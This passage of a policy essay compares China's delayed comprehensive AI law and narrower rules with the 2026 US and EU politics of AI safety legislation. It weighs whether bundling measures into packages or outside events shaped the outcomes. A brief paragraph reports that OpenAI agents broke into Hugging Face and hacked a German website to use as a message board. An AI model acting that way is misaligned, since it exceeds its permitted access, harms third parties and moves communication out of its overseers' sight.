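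The legislature's plan treats AI legislation much the same way. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) schedules 34 bills for review during the year. Legislation on the healthy development of AI is on a separate list of preparatory projects, to be reviewed as circumstances allow. The committee had no AI law to vote on when it passed legislation on 6 November 2026. That day it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports.

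Companies had argued for this delay. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that industry leaders cited American chip restrictions and the gap with American rivals, and said existing laws were enough. The Carnegie Endowment also sees the delay as part of the wider push for growth. There is also a reasonable legal argument for it. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences favours narrow rules first, because a single law covering medicine, cars and chatbots might contain little except vague principles. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) has English excerpts from the interview where he argued this.

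Zhi also suggests, perhaps without meaning to, that the delay weakens enforcement. He wants China to move its rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessments into higher-level legislation at a suitable time, so that they are easier to enforce. These duties now rest mainly on ministry rules, which can set only small fines of their own. A comprehensive law could set much heavier penalties for breaching the same duties and cover companies' internal use of AI.

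China's proposed AI law might equally become a law for promoting the industry. In the full interview (李, 2026, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*), Zhi says legislation should give prominence to encouraging innovation, though he also wants strong protection for privacy and against discrimination. Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* reports that a Justice Ministry briefing listed the AI law under scientific and technological innovation, next to a law on low-altitude aviation such as drones. That classification suggests which officials will be asked about the law first, though it doesn't settle what the law will say.

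On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, again promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. China still had no such law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The NDRC is a powerful ministry, so its involvement could help the law advance, but it would also bring a ministry responsible for growth closer to the drafting.

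### Narrow rules in the meantime

Despite the delay, Chinese regulators and legislators have kept adding narrower AI rules, and these rules vary widely in what they require.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that combines support for research, algorithms and infrastructure with ethical standards and risk monitoring, according to China Services Info. In China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025), a spokesman for the legislature presented it as a way to balance development and security. The article is mostly a statement of aims. It sets out what the state should support and supervise, and gives AI companies no specific new duty. The amendment's general update of cybersecurity law may affect them more, because it raised the law's highest fines to 10 million yuan, and the Interim Measures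 rely on this law, among others, to punish violations.

The labelling rules are more concrete. Since September 2025, services have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The rules apply to developers' products and to the platforms that spread the content, so a fake video should still carry its hidden label after somebody reposts it. They also serve the state's interest in tracing content, which helps explain why it issued them in March 2025 while the comprehensive law was stuck. The Carnegie Endowment saw them as one sign that the leadership was tightening control again after DeepSeek restored its confidence.

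The CAC's December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI, which cover services such as companion chatbots, go further into personal safety. Providers would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over when a user says they intend to kill themselves. Children would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. The draft also encourages companies to develop such services for older people who need company. Here the development goal and the safety duties support each other, because families are unlikely to trust a companion that might encourage a lonely relative to harm themselves.

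AI safety rules can also reach China's legislature as part of a broader law, as those for self-driving cars did. A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that reached the legislature in August 2026 includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Ministry of Public Security drafted the revision. Legislators therefore began reviewing national rules for one dangerous use of AI before they had a comprehensive AI bill, because those rules were in a law that had to cover many other traffic matters anyway.

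### Targets for adoption, promises on safety

China's state plans contain more safety language than most Western industrial programmes, but very little of it imposes binding duties. The largest programme, AI Plus, aims to put AI into industry, public services and daily life. The State Council published the programme's main policy document in August 2025.

| Document | Goal for growth | Safety wording | Duty on AI developers |
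|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 | Guard against opaque models, false output and discrimination; build systems for monitoring, warnings and emergencies | None of its own |
| Party recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | Carry out AI Plus across the economy | Strengthen AI governance; improve laws, rules and ethical standards | None |
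| Action plan for greener data centres, July 2024 | Over 80% green electricity for new data centres at national computing hubs | None about AI models | None about AI models |

SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, summarises the AI Plus targets. A local official can count the companies that use AI agents and report the total to Beijing. Nobody has set a matching target for safety, such as the share of agents tested by an independent laboratory. According to Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026), the government's March 2026 annual work report expanded AI Plus and encouraged large-scale commercial use.

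Provinces respond to the targets they can measure. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, said it would build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Other local governments and state-owned companies hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models in 2025, partly because officials wanted to show that they were carrying out national policy. A province that tested those models slowly and adopted them late could have reported little measurable benefit from its caution.

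China's green computing targets set no conditions on the safety of AI models. A data centre can meet them with efficient cooling and wind power, whatever its customers are training. Joe Biden's 2025 order on federal sites required both clean power and cooperation with model evaluations, so a government can combine the two. The NDRC helps write both the energy targets and AI policy, and could propose combining them more easily than an American agency could. It seems to have felt no need to, since Chinese regulators already control access to the public market through filing requirements.

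### Whether plans dilute safety or pay for it

Critics can cite the 2023 rules, the missing law and the lopsided targets as evidence that development goals weaken Chinese safety controls, much as industrial goals do in Europe. But one can also argue that putting safety in state plans gives it money, technical staff and officials who have to report progress. A line in a plan can matter more in China than elsewhere because ministries use plans to justify budgets and start new work. The legislature also passed a law on national development planning in March 2026, which may make it harder for officials to ignore the plans.

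The best evidence for the second reading is the work on standards. Between May and July 2023, the national committee for information security standards listed 48 standards it planned to write, including three on generative AI. It then produced detailed security requirements that told developers how to check training data and test answers. These requirements turned a vague duty to "take effective measures" into tasks that companies could carry out and officials could check. The July text may therefore have been weaker than the draft on paper but changed more in practice, because nobody could have obeyed the draft.

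However, most of this work went into controlling content. A test that asks a chatbot hundreds of political questions does not show whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. On the most serious risks, China has mainly relied on voluntary measures. Around the start of 2025, sixteen companies made safety commitments similar to those from the Seoul summit. A group of Chinese institutions also formed an association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment finds the association's claim to government support credible. Xi has also warned the party's leaders that AI could bring unprecedented risks. These are reasons to expect stronger rules, but none of them is binding so far.

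The first reading therefore describes privacy and internal use quite well, while the second describes content control. The outcome differs from what followed Britain's turn to security, since Chinese rules kept a general duty to prevent discrimination that the party could easily have dropped. That duty probably survived because it cost companies little and didn't threaten anyone in government.

Chinese rules may also be easier to strengthen again than European or American ones. The CAC finished its deep synthesis regulation five days before ChatGPT appeared, then judged the regulation inadequate and published a new draft within five months. No minority in a legislature could demand something in return. Officials can weaken a rule just as quickly for the same reason. People who lose a protection, such as the chatbot users whom companies may now profile, have no votes to withhold and little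 chance to learn who agreed to the change.

If a draft of the comprehensive law appears, it will be the best test of the two readings. A draft that requires assessments of powerful models before companies use them internally, with penalties large enough to matter to Alibaba or Tencent, would show that the planners' involvement had helped safety. If the draft makes the adoption targets law but says only that the state "encourages" risk monitoring, the critics will have the better case.

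## Was it the package or the events around it?

China's leaders loosened their chatbot rules when ChatGPT made them feel behind, and tightened control again after DeepSeek restored their confidence. A sceptic about bundling would expect a similar pattern everywhere, with accidents, elections, money and technical delays determining how strict AI rules will be, and legislators then writing the result into whatever bill is available.

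The sceptic can explain much of the EU's omnibus without mentioning bargaining. The technical standards were late, so legislators would probably have delayed the high-risk duties even in a bill that did nothing else. The United States in 2026 supports the sceptic's view even more strongly, because so much happened there outside the negotiations.

### Mythos and the summer's incidents

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations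 so that they could repair their software first.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how quickly officials reacted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves medicines. In March, the White House was still asking Congress for light national rules and preemption. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the June order on model reviews didn't mention preemption, which had been a priority six months earlier.

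Still, the order was voluntary, and most leading developers had already agreed to similar testing. CSIS concludes that Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach. The White House had also cancelled a 21 May signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, which Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) blame on "a few last-minute calls". That episode supports the sceptic in a different way, because industry could use its access to the president to weaken a safety measure even when the text contained no competing measure.

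In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 4 September, the public learned that other OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Days later, a researcher who had just left Anthropic said that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). In October, former insiders gave similar warnings to New York's city council (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*).

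Senator Josh Hawley responded to the Hugging Face breach by sending OpenAI 16 detailed questions on 9 September, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). A week later, 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), cited the incidents and whistleblowers in a letter to the Senate. They asked for binding standards that would still let states set stricter ones.

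Congress as a whole did much less. Irwin found no committee preparing a hearing, even though 20 representatives had asked for one. The Senate had about eight working weeks left in the year and the House six, and Irwin expected the defence bill to take up most of the time after the election. Gold reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Four days later, Gold and Wu described continuing disagreement (*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). If incidents alone produced laws, safety advocates would probably have made much more progress in September.

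### Money, opinion and the November elections

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Recipients included Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and which wants light national rules that override state laws, and Public First, which Anthropic backs and which wants stronger safeguards.

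The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). This spending doesn't explain stronger safety bills well, though the industry's defeats may have made legislators less afraid to support them.

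Public opinion probably put steady pressure on politicians, but it doesn't easily explain why officials changed course in April, because voters already supported regulation. CSIS wrote in June that polls continued to show strong support for federal regulation, even if it slowed innovation. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on 3 November, but opposing a data centre doesn't necessarily mean supporting the testing of AI models.

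Democrats won both chambers that night and will take control in January 2027. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). An election can change AI policy even if most people voted on other issues, and commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to this result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits voters' anxiety about the technology, while Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue.

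On 19 November, 16 days after the election, three House members published the outline of what became the SAFE AI draft (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a law in early 2027 with mandatory testing and narrower preemption than the July FRONTIER Act (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

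### What changed and what stayed the same

The sceptic's best evidence is that Washington's position on AI safety changed a lot between 2025 and 2026, while the ways it combines bills hardly changed.

| Matter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main must-pass bill for AI riders | Defence act | Defence act |
| How supporters sought preemption | By joining it to other measures | By joining it to other measures |
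| Federal duties on frontier developers offered in return | None | Audits and incident reports, then also a power to stop dangerous models |
| White House reviews of models before release | None | Voluntary, for hacking abilities |
| Party due to control Congress the next January | Republicans | Democrats |

If bundling itself had driven the change, the first two rows should differ between the years, but they don't. The difference was in how much Jay Obernolte offered in exchange for preemption, after Mythos led Lori Trahan to negotiate.

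Timing also limits what each event can explain. The November result can't have caused the June offer, though Republicans' expectation of losing could have. The September resignation came too late to affect the July bill. Of these events, only Mythos came early enough to explain the whole sequence.

These events are not entirely separate from the bargaining. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes companies warning about their own systems while trying to shape the rules for them. Anthropic chose when and how to announce Mythos, and OpenAI officials knew about the German website for weeks before the public did. Safety rules can also produce events, because a law that requires incident reports reveals incidents that a company might have kept quiet.

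### Why the record can mislead

Most packages that fail never become public. Historians recorded enough failed alliance talks for Paul Poast to compare them with successful ones, but nobody keeps such a record for AI bills. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and preemption of state laws. The public knows about it from a Reuters report, which Stan (2026) summarises in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Committee chairs may have rejected many other combinations that no reporter heard about. If those mostly contained strict safety rules, the known cases make packages look better for safety than they are.

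Legislators also don't choose at random which rules to put in packages. Suppose packaging has no effect, and 80% of cheap safety rules survive but only 20% of costly ones do. Suppose also that legislators put 80 cheap rules and 20 costly ones into packages, and introduce 20 cheap rules and 80 costly ones alone. On average, 68 of the packaged rules survive and only 32 of the others do. Packaging then seems to double a rule's chances of survival, even though it has no effect.

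The bias could also go the other way. If advocates use packages only for rules that could not pass alone, packaged rules will fail often, and packages will look useless even when they help. Preemption fits this pattern, because its supporters kept looking for new packages after earlier ones failed. The fiscal 2026 defence act probably fits the first pattern, since its AI safety sections were easy to accept.

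There are also very few cases. Mythos, the incidents, public opinion, campaign money and the election are five possible causes. Even if each could only be present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and the United States in 2026 is an example of only one, with all five present. Comparing 2026 with 2025 doesn't help much, because most of the five changed between the two years.

### Three comparisons that help

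Researchers can learn more by comparing provisions than by comparing whole years, for example by following one clause through different packages. Preemption failed in two packages in 2025 and met strong opposition in June 2026, but won over groups such as Public Knowledge in July. Mythos had been widely known since April, so the July bill's new terms explain the change between June and July much better than Mythos does. The comparison is imperfect because the clause itself became narrower.

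Clauses in the same package share a legislature, a deadline and a political mood, so these can't easily explain why one clause did better than another. The EU's omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach but left medical devices under it, even though standards were late for both. Late standards therefore can't explain the difference, but something in the negotiations probably does. Events can still affect one clause more than another. The scandal over Grok's deepfakes led to a ban on nudification apps but did not stop the delay of high-risk duties.

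Comparing similar clauses inside and outside packages gives the sceptic's case its strongest support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces requirements for outside audits through several state bills. New York's RAISE Act required audits at first, but legislators removed the duty after fierce opposition, although the act offered no computing cluster or other industrial benefit in exchange. California's SB 53, which included a public computing cluster, gained an audit duty in July 2025 and lost it before the final vote. Illinois kept the duty in a stand-alone law. Legislators can evidently weaken a safety rule, or pass a strong one, without a package.

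Bans on non-consensual intimate images support the same conclusion, since one passed alone in the United States and another passed inside the EU omnibus. However, Illinois and New York differ in ways other than bundling, as do the US Congress and the European Parliament. A better test would be for one legislature to consider the same audit duty twice in a session, once alone and once in a package, but this rarely happens.

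### How events and packages could work together

The sceptic's account doesn't have to compete with bargaining theory. Events can change the no-deal outcome, and negotiators can then decide which provisions benefit.

In the earlier worked example, an audit rule was worth 6 to the safety bloc and −2 to the growth bloc. Preemption was worth −3 to the safety bloc and 3 to the growth bloc. If both measures pass together, the safety bloc gains 3 and the growth bloc gains 1, so both blocs agree to the trade.

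Now suppose an election gives the safety bloc an even chance of passing the audit rule next year without giving anything up. By waiting, the safety bloc would gain 3 on average, the same as under the old trade, and the growth bloc would lose 1 on average. If the trade instead used a preemption clause half as harmful to the safety bloc and half as valuable to the growth bloc, the safety bloc would gain 4.5 and the growth bloc would lose 0.5. Both would prefer this to waiting. Before the election, the growth bloc would have refused this trade because it could have kept current law and lost nothing.

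This resembles what happened after November, when Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to leave stronger state laws in place. It also explains why supporters of preemption had to offer more in 2026, without assuming that Mythos or the election determined the terms. The July bill lost its whistleblower protection and its money for the federal testing centre because the June package was cut down, and no incident explains either loss. The whistleblower protection was dropped just weeks before insiders' warnings became national news.

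The combined account explains less about the White House's June order. Mythos was alarming because it could hack, so an order about hacking might simply have been a response to that event, whatever the security agencies wanted. The order doesn't cover biological weapons, which presumably still worried security officials. That omission fits the sceptic's account slightly better than the view that rules survive when they serve a security agenda.

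### What 2027 could show

A stand-alone frontier law in 2027 would be strong evidence for the sceptic if it required audits or testing and gave its opponents nothing in return. If Congress passes Hashim's predicted law with narrower preemption, the combined account will look better, because legislators will still have made a concession to get the safety rules, though a smaller one than before.

This is a useful test because Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House. With full attendance, they would then need four Republican senators to end debate, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Democrats may therefore have to offer Trump something he wants. If he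 signs a costly safety law without getting anything in return, the sceptic's case becomes much stronger.

Preemption might also return after public concern fades. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, warns that the industry will use its money and access to win Democrats back. If preemption returned with nothing in exchange, as in 2025, both the sceptic's account and bargaining theory could explain it, because advocates would have less public support and so a worse alternative to a deal. But if Congress passed preemption together with strong audits in a quieter year, that would favour bargaining theory, because a trade for preemption could explain the audits and there would be no recent incident or public anger to explain them instead.

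The next serious incident will offer another test. If a law follows within a few months, whatever the time of year, the package probably matters little. If legislators introduce bills immediately but pass nothing until the December defence act, and then keep only the parts the armed services committees want, the package will have affected both when the rules passed and which ones survived.
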